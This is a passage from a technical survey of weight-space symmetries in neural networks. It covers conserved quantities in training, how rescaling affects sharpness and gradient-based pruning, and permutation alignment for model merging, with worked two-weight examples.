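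Only the formula for the sums can be computed before training, because it requires just the initial value and the training settings. At these settings, it predicts that weight decay of 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001 will shrink the sums to about 68%, 14% and 2% of their initial values. The other two formulas can't be computed in advance because they contain gradient norms, which Kunin and colleagues recorded during the same run. In discrete form, these formulas are exact identities for SGD. Their match with the measurements confirms the calculations and the continuous approximation.

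Momentum, which carries part of each step over into later steps, makes the sums behave like a damped spring. In the runs with weight decay 0.005, a momentum of 0.99 was enough to make the sums oscillate, as the theory predicts.

Tanaka and Kunin (2021), in *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, argue that breaking these laws can help training. For weights that feed batch normalization, only the direction affects the network's output. Doubling such a weight vector halves its gradient, and a step of a given length turns the longer vector half as far, so its direction changes a quarter as fast. Each gradient step is perpendicular to the vector and makes it longer. Large gradients therefore reduce the effective learning rate, and weight decay gradually raises it again. Tanaka and Kunin show that the resulting schedule has the same mathematical form as RMSProp's, an optimizer that divides each step by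 the recent size of the gradients.

To test whether changes in filter norms affect performance, VGG-11 was trained on Tiny ImageNet with the norm of every filter reset to its initial value after each step. The reset doesn't change the network's function, so any difference must come from the later training steps. At a learning rate of about 0.001, the reset made almost no difference. At about 0.03, networks whose norms could change performed better. This is stronger evidence than a match between theoretical curves and training runs, because the experiment changed only the norms.

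In 2023 Bo Zhao and others extended the derivation to activations with more general symmetry groups (described in the survey by Zhao and colleagues). Their method recovers the ReLU law. It also gives a law resembling conservation of angular momentum for radial activations, which multiply the whole hidden vector by a factor that depends on its length. In small two-layer networks, the conserved quantities correlated strongly with how fast training converged and how sharply curved the resulting minimum was.

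### How weight decay and noise select a point

The smallest example has two weights a and b and the loss ½(ab − 1)². Every point on the curve ab = 1 is a perfect solution, and gradient flow preserves a² − b². Suppose training has reached a = 2, b = 0.5. Without weight decay it stays there. Weight decay shrinks both weights and the loss pushes their product back towards 1, so the point slides along the curve. The loss cannot affect a² − b² under gradient flow, which leaves

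a² − b² = 3.75 e^(−2λt).

After this difference halves, the weights are about (1.52, 0.66), and after it halves again, they are about (1.25, 0.80). They approach (1, 1), the positive solution with the smallest norm, because a² + b² = (a − b)² + 2 whenever ab = 1. Weight decay also shrinks the product slightly, so it ends at 1 − λ rather than exactly 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, each halving takes about 6,900 steps, so a short training run may end far from the smallest-norm point.

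*Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) proves under mild assumptions that every conserved quantity of gradient flow with weight decay comes in this way from a conserved quantity of gradient flow without weight decay. In an attention head, W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K decays towards zero at the same rate, e^(−2λt).

Random batches also move the weights along the orbit. This may seem impossible, since each batch's gradient is perpendicular to the orbit, but finite steps have a second-order effect. Suppose that the average error at (2, 0.5) is zero, but each batch gives a random error e. The gradient is then (eb, ea), and one step changes a² − b² by

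η²e² (b² − a²).

This always brings a² and b² closer together. The smaller weight b receives the larger kicks, because its gradient is proportional to a.

*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this to a class of symmetries that includes rescaling and the basis changes of queries and keys. Except in degenerate cases, each such symmetry has a single equilibrium on each orbit, possibly infinitely far away, and the noise pushes the weights towards it from any starting point. For a ReLU neuron without weight decay, the equilibrium is where the incoming and outgoing weights have equal gradient noise, which need not be the point with the smallest norm. With weight decay, the weights settle where the effects of noise and decay cancel.

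Ziyin and colleagues ran SGD and full-batch gradient descent from the same starting point in a matrix factorization experiment. SGD ended near the predicted equilibrium, while full-batch gradient descent ended an order of magnitude away from it. SGD's drift toward the equilibrium is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, and it stops if the network fits every training example exactly. Ziyin and colleagues consider such a fit irrelevant for large language models, which have far more training text than they can fit exactly.

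### Learning rates at the edge of stability

Gradient descent with learning rate η cannot settle at a minimum where the loss has curvature above 2/η. Training often reaches this limit, after which the weights oscillate. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. At a point (a, b) on the curve of minima ab = 1, the largest curvature of the loss is a² + b². This equals 4.25 at (2, 0.5), so that solution becomes unstable at learning rates above 0.47.

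Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis analysed this regime with a differential equation for the average path of the oscillating weights. In the two-weight model, they proved that oscillation along the steepest direction always reduces |a² − b²|. Once the curvature no longer exceeds 2/η, the weights can settle without becoming fully balanced. For η = 0.9, any solution with |a² − b²| up to 0.97 is stable. Each of their three runs ended at the largest stable value of |a² − b²| for its learning rate.

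The two-weight model may also explain why conserved quantities correlated with sharpness in Zhao's small networks. At a solution, the curvature is the square root of (a² − b²)² + 4. Gradient flow conserves a² − b², so its initial value determines this curvature.

In a matrix factorization with three conserved quantities, oscillation changed all three during training, even though the weights oscillated in only one direction at a time. For a two-layer ReLU network, the explicit formula holds only until the oscillation switches a neuron on or off. In the experiments this happened after fewer than ten steps, so for ReLU the theory covers only the beginning of the oscillatory regime.

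### Teleportation along an orbit

Equivalent weights can train at different speeds, so a technique called teleportation interrupts training, moves the weights to a better point on their orbit, and then resumes. According to Zhao and colleagues' survey, Armenta and others choose the new point at random, which increases the expected size of the gradient. A 2022 method by Zhao and others searches for the point with the largest gradient.

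The 2022 method has a theoretical link to Newton's method, which uses curvature to choose better steps. Suppose a point has the longest gradient g of all points with the same loss. Moving along this level set then doesn't change |g|² to first order, so the gradient of |g|², which is 2Hg, is parallel to g, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. H⁻¹g is then also parallel to g, so at that point gradient descent moves along the same line as Newton's method.

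In the two-weight model, the product ab changes at a rate proportional to a² + b². At ab = 0.5, teleporting the weights from (0.71, 0.71) to (2, 0.25) makes training about four times as fast, but a four times larger learning rate would have the same immediate effect. The unbalanced weights lead to a solution with larger curvature, which lowers the largest stable learning rate from 1 to about 0.45. A fair test of teleportation therefore has to tune the learning rate both with and without it. Along the curve ab = 0.5, the gradient grows without limit as a increases, so no point has the largest gradient.

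Other methods move the weights in the opposite direction. Stock and others (2019) and Saul (2023) rescale ReLU neurons to minimize the norm of the weights. In the two-weight model, the minimum-norm point is also where the gradient is smallest. The survey reports faster convergence for teleportation, and faster training and better test accuracy for norm minimization, but gives no figures. It also describes a 2024 method that moves the weights to points with different curvature and that improved generalization in experiments.

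One can instead make the optimizer insensitive to where the weights lie on the orbit. Path-SGD (2015) does this for rescaling by using products of weights along paths from input to output to measure distances between networks. The natural gradient on Wang and Wang's quotient space has the same purpose.

### Transformers and Adam

Marcotte and colleagues extended the theory of conserved quantities to the components of Transformers. For a single attention head, they found all conserved quantities of gradient flow, but for several heads they left open whether their list is complete. Adding a skip connection around a block doesn't change its conserved quantities, and each block keeps the same ones inside a deeper network. Under suitable assumptions, SGD also keeps these quantities approximately constant, with an error bound proportional to the square of the step size.

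Most Transformers, however, are trained with Adam, which divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. Without the running averages, each weight moves by a fixed amount against the sign of its gradient, so the step depends on the choice of coordinates. For the gradient (3, 1), the step is along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (2.83, −1.41) and its signs are (1, −1), which in the original coordinates is a step along (1.41, 0). With plain gradient descent, rotating the basis of the queries and keys only rotates the learned weights, but with Adam it can change the function that the head learns.

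Marcotte and colleagues studied this simplified Adam in the limit of infinitely small steps. For two-layer linear networks and attention layers, they found numerically that no conserved quantity remains, except in the case of two single weights a and b, where |a| − |b| stays constant. If training starts at (a, b) = (2, 0.25) with the target ab = 1, gradient flow ends at about (2.04, 0.49), while the simplified Adam ends at about (2.20, 0.45).

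For a Transformer trained with Adam, even the best-tested formulas, those of Kunin and colleagues, therefore do not predict how W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K changes. Smaller steps do not fix this. In the two-weight example, the change in a² − b² per step is proportional to η under Adam, but to η² under plain gradient descent. Taking ten times as many steps, each a tenth as long, cuts the total drift roughly tenfold under gradient descent but leaves it about the same under Adam.

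## Experiments that change the weights but not the function

Training leaves a network at one point of its orbit, but an experimenter can move it to any other. The experimenter applies an exact symmetry to a trained network, checks that the outputs have not changed, and repeats a measurement made on the original weights. If the result differs, the measurement depends on the choice of coordinates as well as on the function. An unchanged result is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the symmetries tried do not affect the measurement. Wang and Wang's tests on GPT-2 only checked the outputs, whereas the experiments below also repeat a measurement.

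### Sharp and flat copies of one minimum

Many researchers have suspected that a network does better on new data if training ends at a flat minimum, where the loss rises slowly in every direction. They reason that the loss on new data resembles a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, and at a flat minimum a slight shift raises the loss only a little.

The two-weight loss L = ½(ab − 1)² from the previous section shows the difficulty. At a solution with ab = 1, the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, is

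(b², 1; 1, a²),

with eigenvalues 0 and a² + b². The largest curvature is therefore 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Adding 0.1 to b raises the loss to 0.005 at the first point and to 0.5 at the second. Yet both points give the same function, so they generalize equally well.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, turned this into theorems about ReLU networks for three common definitions of flatness:

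- The largest eigenvalue or the trace of the Hessian. Rescaling multiplies some second derivatives by α² and others by 1/α², so every minimum with a nonzero Hessian has equivalent copies with arbitrarily large curvature.
- The highest loss within a distance ε. If we shrink the first layer until its norm is ε, this neighbourhood contains a network whose first layer is zero and whose output is constant. From (0.1, 10), for example, a step of 0.1 leads to (0, 10), where the loss is ½.
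- The volume of the connected region in which the loss stays close to its minimum. This volume is infinite for every minimum. In the two-weight model, the region is a strip along the curve ab = 1, which gets narrower as a grows but still has infinite area.

*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) derives how the trace changes along the orbit for a wider class of continuous symmetries. The trace is a sum of exponentials, which in the two-weight model is e²ᵗ + e⁻²ᵗ at the point (eᵗ, e⁻ᵗ). The symmetry also produces the zero eigenvalue. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point about shallow networks, where some of the loss surface's flat directions come from how the weights represent the predictor.

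Dinh and colleagues also make a broader argument that needs no symmetry. Reparameterizing the same family of functions can make a given minimum as sharp or flat as one likes. They accept that, among the minima that training finds, those that generalize well have tended to be flatter. Their theorems rule out flatness as an explanation for generalization only when nobody has specified and justified the parameterization.

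### Sharpness without the symmetries

Some measures were already unaffected by rescaling. One is the path norm, which Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro used in 2015 for Path-SGD. It multiplies the weights along each path from input to output, squares each product, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum. For 3 relu(2x + 1), the paths from the input and from the bias give a sum of 6² + 3² = 45, and 6 relu(x + 0.5) gives the same sum. But a general change of basis can alter the path norm. The linear network 3(2x + 1) − x has a sum of 46, while the equivalent 3(3x + 1) − 4x has 106.

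Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and others proposed in 2021, perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. Replacing a by a(1 + u) and b by b(1 + v) gives the product ab(1 + u)(1 + v), so for given u and v the effect on the loss depends only on ab. The largest curvature with respect to u and v is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) proves that any symmetry that multiplies individual weights by constants leaves adaptive sharpness unchanged.

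They also tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts generalization, mostly in Transformers. Among 56 image classifiers trained from scratch on ImageNet, its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. Across their experiments, it was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate than to generalization. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data that differed from the training data. Dinh's objection based on rescaling therefore cannot explain why sharpness fails as a predictor here.

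Another possible explanation is that adaptive sharpness ignores most of attention's symmetries. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) therefore measures sharpness on the quotient space, where each orbit is a single point. Its geodesic sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a given distance along geodesics, which are the counterparts of straight lines in a curved space. The metric, which defines the length of small steps, must give corresponding steps the same length everywhere on an orbit.

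In the two-weight model, one suitable metric measures relative changes in a and b. Under this metric, moving along a geodesic perpendicular to the orbit multiplies both weights by eᵘ, whereas adaptive sharpness uses the first-order approximation 1 + u. For u = 0.1, the loss rises from zero to 0.0245 along the geodesic and to 0.0221 with the approximation. For attention heads, da Silva and colleagues also approximate the geodesics, but include higher-order terms.

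They compared the measures on three sets of networks. In the diagonal networks, each of 200 inputs has its own pair of weights, as in the two-weight model. The other networks are image classifiers fine-tuned from the CLIP model, and BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between sharpness and the generalization gap, which is 1 if both rank every pair of networks the same way and −1 if they always disagree:

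| Networks | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, first metric | Geodesic, second metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| 72 CLIP models on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Accounting for the symmetries strengthened the correlation in every case, but its sign differed between tasks. On ImageNet, the sharper of two models had the smaller gap in about 85% of pairs, while on MNLI the flatter one did in 64% to 69%. Someone with a new task would therefore not know which to prefer, and da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the measure's use for prediction. Adaptive sharpness also gives negative correlations, so the quotient did not cause them.

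Removing the orbits also doesn't determine how to measure the distance between different functions. The losses ½(ab − 1)² and ½(ab − 10)² both have curvature 1 at their minima, ab = 1 and ab = 10, if we measure changes in the product ab. If we measure relative changes in the weights, the curvatures are 2 and 200. Both measures respect the symmetry, so Dinh's broader argument about coordinates still applies. In da Silva's experiments, though, the choice between two metrics made little difference.

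*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) fixes a metric and proves bounds for networks that fit their training data perfectly. If stochastic gradient descent with learning rate η and batches of B examples is stable near such a solution, the trace of the Hessian on the quotient is at most 2B/η. Under further assumptions, a small trace limits how fast the output changes with the input, which bounds the error on new data. In a test with ten hidden neurons and 25 training examples, 11 of 27 combinations of learning rate and batch size were stable, and all 11 satisfied the first bound. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't test whether the bound is tight enough to predict generalization.

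Other invariant measures may do better. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that the negative Rényi entropy of the Hessian correlates strongly with generalization. This measure increases as the curvature concentrates in fewer directions. A training method that penalizes it also outperformed earlier sharpness-aware methods.

Yet flatness may be the wrong property to look for in some tasks, whatever the coordinates. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) found two-layer ReLU networks for which flatness provably implies generalization, and others for which some of the flattest solutions fail on new data. For some networks in the second group, sharpness-minimizing algorithms still found solutions that generalize, so something other than flatness must have helped. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp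 Minima* (2025) found both sharp and flat models that generalize perfectly on synthetic tasks.

One can also combine ordinary sharpness with the size of the weights, as *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) does. The paper argues that the combination is more robust because rescalings that reduce one term often increase the other. The two-weight model is an exception, since the curvature and the squared norm are both a² + b². Even there, a learner that minimizes both would move to (1, 1) from any positive solution, and the lowest value on an orbit no longer depends on the starting point.

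### Which heads do gradients call important?

Engineers also use gradients to decide which parts of a trained network matter. For example, they may rank attention heads by the length of the loss gradient with respect to each head's weights, and prune (remove) the heads at the bottom. *Same Function, Different Gradients* tests such rules by multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c. This scaling is an exact symmetry even with RoPE. It divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c. If these gradients had squared lengths q and k before, their combined squared length is now

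q/c² + kc².

With q = k = 1, this is 2 for c = 1 and 9.11 for c = 3, and it has no upper limit. Choosing c separately for each head can therefore produce any ranking of the heads, as long as no gradient is zero.

The models were text classifiers, an image Transformer, two sizes of GPT-2 and the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. The study also rescaled the value weights, with the inverse scaling applied to the output weights, and rescaled the channels of TinyLlama's gated blocks. None of the classifiers' predictions changed.

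In 66 tests on single attention layers of the text classifiers, a median of one of the three heads with the longest gradients was still in the top three after rescaling. Two random sets of three heads from 12 share 0.75 heads on average, so little of the original ranking was left. Some forms of private training limit each example's influence by shortening its gradient if it is longer than a threshold. With the threshold set at the original median length, rescaling moved a median of 20.8% of the examples across it.

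Pruning showed the largest practical effect. In an ELECTRA model that classifies sentence sentiment, removing the 22 lowest-ranked heads left accuracy at 50.92% with the original weights, which is about chance, and at 94.84% with the rescaled weights. This was the largest accuracy gap in 14 such tests, even though the two sets of pruned heads shared 18 heads and no other pair overlapped more. The agreement between two rankings is therefore a poor guide to how much their differences affect accuracy.

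Three alternative scores gave the same top three heads in all 66 tests. One removes each head in turn and measures the effect on the output. Another multiplies the norm of each gradient by the norm of the corresponding weights, so that c cancels. The third rescales each pair of matrices to equal norms before computing the gradient. A score that does not depend on the coordinates can still be a poor one, because even if both copies of a model lose the same heads after balancing, those may be the wrong heads to remove.

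LoRA adapters pose a further problem, because the basis determines what the parts are. An adapter's weight change is a product of two thin matrices, which is a sum of simple terms, one per coordinate of the space between them. The same product has many such decompositions. For example, the identity matrix is both

(1, 0; 0, 0) + (0, 0; 0, 1) and (1, −10; 0, 0) + (0, 10; 0, 1).

Deleting the second term changes the matrix by an amount of size 1 in the first case and about 10 in the second. The study derives a gradient score for the whole product that stays the same under any change of basis, but this score cannot rank individual coordinates.

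### Similar vectors in one basis, dissimilar in another

Researchers often use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, to measure how similarly a network represents two inputs. Hidden vectors of (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a similarity of 0.71. Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 and dividing the weights applied to it by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, but the vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 10), and their similarity falls to 0.10.

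Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured this effect in two small image classifiers by multiplying the last hidden vector by an invertible matrix D and the final layer's weights by D⁻¹. Cosine similarities changed by an average of 0.13 in a network for handwritten digits and 0.05 in a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 images. In both networks, the sets of ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had a Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by all members) of about 0.72. This means that the sets share about 8.4 of their ten members, so only about 16% of the neighbours changed, not the 28% that Cain infers.

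The effect grows with the condition number of D, the ratio between its largest and smallest stretch. When this number is 1, D is a rotation or reflection, possibly with uniform scaling, and preserves all angles. At a condition number of 20, the nearest neighbour changed for 37% of the images.

Cain suggests either using comparison methods that a change of basis does not affect or fixing the basis by whitening, which transforms the hidden vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. After whitening, any two equivalent bases differ by at most a rotation, so cosine similarities no longer depend on D. But in the digits network, the variances in different directions ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the weakest direction about 49 times as much as the strongest. If the weakest direction contains mostly noise, the similarities will too.

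### What an elementwise activation protects

Cain's transformed networks have an extra matrix D between the hidden layer and the output. For ordinary weights to absorb D, the hidden layer would have to output Dh instead of h, and an elementwise activation usually prevents this. For example, a matrix can turn the outputs relu(x) and relu(−x) into their difference, x, but no ReLU neuron can output x for all inputs, because ReLU is never negative. Only permutations, combined with positive scalings for ReLU or sign flips for tanh, can pass through the activation.

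The exact symmetries of a ReLU network can change cosine similarities, because positive scalings can stretch the coordinates unequally, as in the example with (1, 0) and (1, 1). Permutations and sign flips preserve every angle, so Sussmann's theorem implies that, for a tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons, all equivalent settings of the same width have the same cosine similarities.

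Weight-space symmetries also affect what we can conclude about single neurons. Rescaling doesn't change which inputs activate a ReLU neuron, and a permutation only moves the neuron. So if some neuron in a layer is active only for pictures of cats, the same is true in every copy of the network that permutations and rescalings can reach. But each neuron can be rescaled separately, so one neuron may respond more strongly than another in one copy and less strongly in the next. In parts of weight space, hidden symmetries can also change whether a layer has a neuron that is active only for cats. And even when the activation function keeps neurons separate, a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

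No activation function acts on individual query and key coordinates, so symmetries can mix them. The residual stream of a typical Llama model is an intermediate case, because its rotation symmetry also mixes coordinates but preserves the angles between token vectors. A claim that some direction in the stream encodes the language of a text therefore remains true if the direction rotates with the stream, while the same claim about coordinate 300 does not.

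### Curvature from a single gradient

If a symmetry acts on the weights as an orthogonal matrix, as a permutation does, applying that matrix to the gradient at one point gives the gradient at the transformed point. One gradient computation therefore gives the gradients at all the points these symmetries reach. *Exploiting weight-space symmetries for approximating curvature* (Artemev, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate the Hessian, which is too large to compute in full for a modern network.

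In the two-weight model, the gradient at (2, 0.25) is (−0.125, −1). Swapping the weights is a symmetry, so the gradient at (0.25, 2) must be (−1, −0.125). Between the two points, the weights change by (−1.75, 1.75) and the gradient changes by (−0.875, 0.875), half as much. The average curvature along the line between them is therefore 0.5, and finding it requires computing only one gradient. But the curvature in that direction is about 2.03 at both ends and −0.27 in the middle, so the average is a poor estimate at any of these points.

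Artemev and colleagues estimate the Hessian by averaging products of gradient entries over the orbit of a whole group of symmetries. The average has a simple structure, so it takes little memory to store and little computation to invert. For a layer with a 3-by-4 weight matrix, a full Hessian has 144 entries. Averaging over permutations of one side leaves 32 numbers to compute, adding sign flips leaves 16, and permuting both sides leaves 4. Larger groups reduce the computation and memory needed, but their orbits reach further from the current weights, where gradients are less informative about local curvature.

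A particular choice of group gives curvature estimates like those behind Shampoo and Muon, two optimizers that transform each weight matrix's gradient as a whole. This offers one explanation of why these optimizers work. The simplest version of the estimate is accurate only up to a scale factor, and it gives no information at an exact minimum, where the gradient is zero.

### Trained weights are not random points on their orbits

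A user of sharpness or gradient scores can reply that nobody measures them at a random equivalent setting. The initialization and the optimizer both influence where on the orbit training ends. Gradient descent can settle at (10, 0.1) only with a learning rate below 0.02, whereas (1, 1) is stable up to a learning rate of 1. Training at ordinary learning rates would therefore not stop at most of the sharp copies in Dinh's theorems. Weight decay and gradient noise also tend to balance the weights.

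In eight public checkpoints, *Same Function, Different Gradients* found that rescaling by factors between 0.837 and 1.077 was enough to give paired matrices equal norms. Such factors change the gradient of a single matrix by at most about 20%, while the rescalings in the 66 tests multiplied the average gradient length by 2 to 3.5. The median results therefore probably overstate how unreliable gradient rankings are in a model that nobody has rescaled, although even the mildest rescalings in the study changed some rankings.

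The coordinates can also carry information about training. Adam treats each coordinate separately, so it could align what a network learns with the coordinate axes even where a symmetry makes the axes arbitrary. Among networks trained in the same way, a measure that depends on the coordinates may predict performance because it reflects how training went. Relying on such a measure is risky, because in Andriushchenko's results sharpness followed the learning rate, and a higher learning rate went with better generalization in some setups and worse in others.

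This defence also relies on the weights keeping their trained values. Several quantization methods rescale neighbouring matrices before reducing the precision of the weights. If an engineer then prunes the model by gradient length, the ranking uses coordinates chosen for compression. The coordinates left by training may not suit pruning either. In the ELECTRA test, the ranking that reduced accuracy to 50.92% came from the original weights.

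## Experiments that align two trained networks and average them

The function relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x for every input. A network can compute it with two hidden neurons, one whose incoming and outgoing weights are both 1 and one whose weights are both −1. Swapping the neurons gives an equivalent network. But if we average the weights of the original and the swapped network, each 1 is averaged with a −1, so all the weights become zero and the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

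Separately trained networks have their neurons in unrelated orders, so averaging two of them could fail because it combines neurons that don't correspond. Experimenters test this by reordering one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging. If the averaged network then performs well, the mismatched order was at least part of the problem.

### The loss barrier

A loss barrier measures the failure along the whole straight line between two weight settings θ_A and θ_B. For a loss L, it is the maximum over t from 0 to 1 of

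L((1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) − [(1 − t)L(θ_A) + tL(θ_B)].

In the example, the network at position t computes (1 − 2t)²x. If L is the squared error at the inputs 1 and −1, the loss is 0 at both endpoints and 1 in the middle, so the barrier is 1. Undoing the swap makes the two endpoints identical and removes the barrier. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero.

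Some papers instead subtract the average of the losses at the two endpoints. The two definitions agree if those losses are equal. But if the loss falls linearly from 1 to 0 along the line, the formula above gives a barrier of 0, while subtracting the average gives 0.5.

### The permutation conjecture

Sidak Pal Singh and Martin Jaggi's *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport* (2019) aligned two networks layer by layer and then averaged them. The alignment is soft, meaning it can match one neuron to a weighted mixture of several. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) reports that ResNet18 image classifiers averaged with this method reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the original networks reached over 93%.

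In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that permutations explain the loss barriers between separately trained networks. Formally, they conjectured that if a network is wide enough, then with high probability SGD finds solutions that have almost no barrier on the straight line between them after their neurons are suitably reordered. Earlier work had found only curved low-loss paths between separately trained networks. Entezari and colleagues left out the rescaling of ReLU neurons because they expected SGD to balance the weights by itself.

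*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) separates two versions of the claim. In the weak version, the reordering may depend on both networks in a pair. In the strong version, each network gets one reordering that works with all the others. The difference matters when averaging three networks, because aligning B and C to A does not guarantee that B and C are connected to each other.

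*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that permutations connect separate sets of solutions in linear networks with invertible weight matrices. The perfect solutions of these networks form separate pieces because a basis change with negative determinant cannot turn smoothly into one with positive determinant. Swapping two neurons changes the sign of the determinant, so permutations join the pieces. However, the paths within a piece may be curved, so this doesn't prove the conjecture even for linear networks.

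Entezari and colleagues proved their conjecture for wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights. For trained networks, they relied on a comparison involving more than 3,000 networks, in which barriers between separately trained networks resembled barriers between randomly reordered copies of a single network. Ainsworth and colleagues object that this resemblance could also occur if no reordering removed the barriers between different solutions. Supporting the conjecture directly requires finding reorderings that remove them.

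Width also reduces barriers without any alignment. For networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, Entezari and colleagues measured a barrier of 0.017 in training error on MNIST digits, compared with 0.80 on CIFAR-100 images. As width grew, the barrier rose until the networks were about wide enough to fit the training data, then fell. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu derive a similar double descent for two-layer ReLU networks after alignment. A small barrier between wide networks after alignment is therefore weak evidence for the conjecture unless the barrier was large beforehand.

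### Weight matching, step by step

The weight-matching method in *Git Re-Basin* searches for the order of B's neurons that brings B's weights closest to A's. Reordering doesn't change the length of B's weight vector, so this order also maximizes the inner product between the two weight vectors.

Suppose the neurons of network A have weights (3, 2, 1) and (−1, 1, 0), listed as outgoing weight, incoming weight and bias. Network B has (−1.2, 0.9, 0.1) and (2.8, 2.1, 0.9). The inner products are:

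| | B's first neuron | B's second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A's first neuron | −1.7 | 13.5 |
| A's second neuron | 2.1 | −0.7 |

Keeping B's order gives a total of −2.4, and swapping its neurons gives 15.6, so the method swaps them. Finding the best pairing for a larger layer of n neurons is a linear assignment problem, like matching n workers to n jobs. There are n! pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows as n³.

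With several hidden layers, the problem becomes circular. To compare the incoming weights of two second-layer neurons, one must know which first-layer neurons correspond, and the best order of the first layer depends in turn on the second. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore work on one layer at a time:

1. Start with B's neurons in their original order.
2. Choose a hidden layer. Score every pair of neurons, one from A and one from B, by the inner product of their incoming weights plus that of their outgoing weights, using the current order of B's neighbouring layers.
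3. Solve the assignment problem and reorder the layer accordingly.
4. Go through the other layers in random order, and repeat the whole pass until nothing changes.

No step can lower the total inner product, so the procedure eventually stops, but not necessarily at the best order. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best order is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers. In a few tests on a randomly reordered copy of a network, the procedure recovered the exact order in three or four passes. It took 3 seconds for a network with three layers of 512 neurons and 33 seconds for ResNet50.

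Weight matching uses no data. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried matching neurons by their activations on training examples. A third, much slower method searches for the neuron order that gives the lowest loss at the midpoint between the two networks. It gave the lowest barriers, but only by a small margin.

### Where reordering worked and where it failed

All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it for very wide versions of ResNet20, but not for the standard width. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, the barrier between two ResNet50 networks fell by 67%.

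The paper also lists failures with networks early in training, VGG networks on MNIST, some learning rates, and ConvNeXt, an architecture with few permutation symmetries.

None of these failures proves that a suitable order doesn't exist. Ainsworth and colleagues call the conjecture essentially impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width, because nobody can check every order. For instance, they found no connectivity early in training, but *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) did. According to Ainsworth and colleagues, that study applied the permutation that aligned the trained networks to their initial weights. The same study found orders that removed the barrier between wide networks but none that did so for narrow ones, though it leaves open the possibility that better orders exist.

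Aligned averaging can combine what two networks have learned. Ainsworth and colleagues split CIFAR-100 so that one network saw mostly the first 50 classes and the other mostly the last 50. The merged network had a lower test loss on all classes than either original, but not a higher accuracy. They also merged as many as 32 models at once, which comes closer to testing the strong version of the conjecture than merging pairs does.

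### Why aligned averages lose their signal

Jordan and colleagues found another cause of barriers. Even after alignment, the paired neurons of two networks respond somewhat differently to the same inputs, and averaging them weakens the signal. If the total inputs of two first-layer neurons have equal variance and correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 + ρ)/2 times the original variance.

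In the opening example ρ is −1, so averaging removes all the variance. Aligned neurons in real networks typically have a correlation of about 0.4, which leaves 70% of the variance. This calculation is exact only for the first layer, but if every layer lost 30%, about 3% would remain after ten layers. In averaged VGG and ResNet50 networks, the variance in the last layers was less than a tenth of its original value, so their outputs hardly changed with the input.

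REPAIR rescales and shifts each neuron of the averaged network so that its mean and standard deviation lie between those of the original neurons. About 5,000 training examples are enough to measure these values. The correction made a large difference to the midpoint networks:

| Aligned networks | Originals | Average | Average after REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 66.0% | 94.1% |
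| ResNet50 on ImageNet | about 77% | below 1% | 56.5% |

Doubling the width of ResNet50 raised the corrected average to 64.2%.

This also explains why *Git Re-Basin* succeeded on ResNets where Singh and Jaggi failed. Ainsworth and colleagues replaced batch normalization with LayerNorm, which renormalizes the activations whenever the network runs and so may prevent the losses from compounding. In Jordan's tests with ResNet20 at eight times the usual width, the average of two aligned LayerNorm networks reached 90.3% accuracy without any correction. With batch normalization, the average reached 32.3%, which REPAIR raised to 94.4%.

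A wrong neuron order therefore accounts for only part of the barrier in deep networks. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected networks no longer lie on the straight line between the originals. Their low barriers support the idea that the two original networks learned similar features, but do not strictly confirm the conjecture.

### One function that no permutation can align

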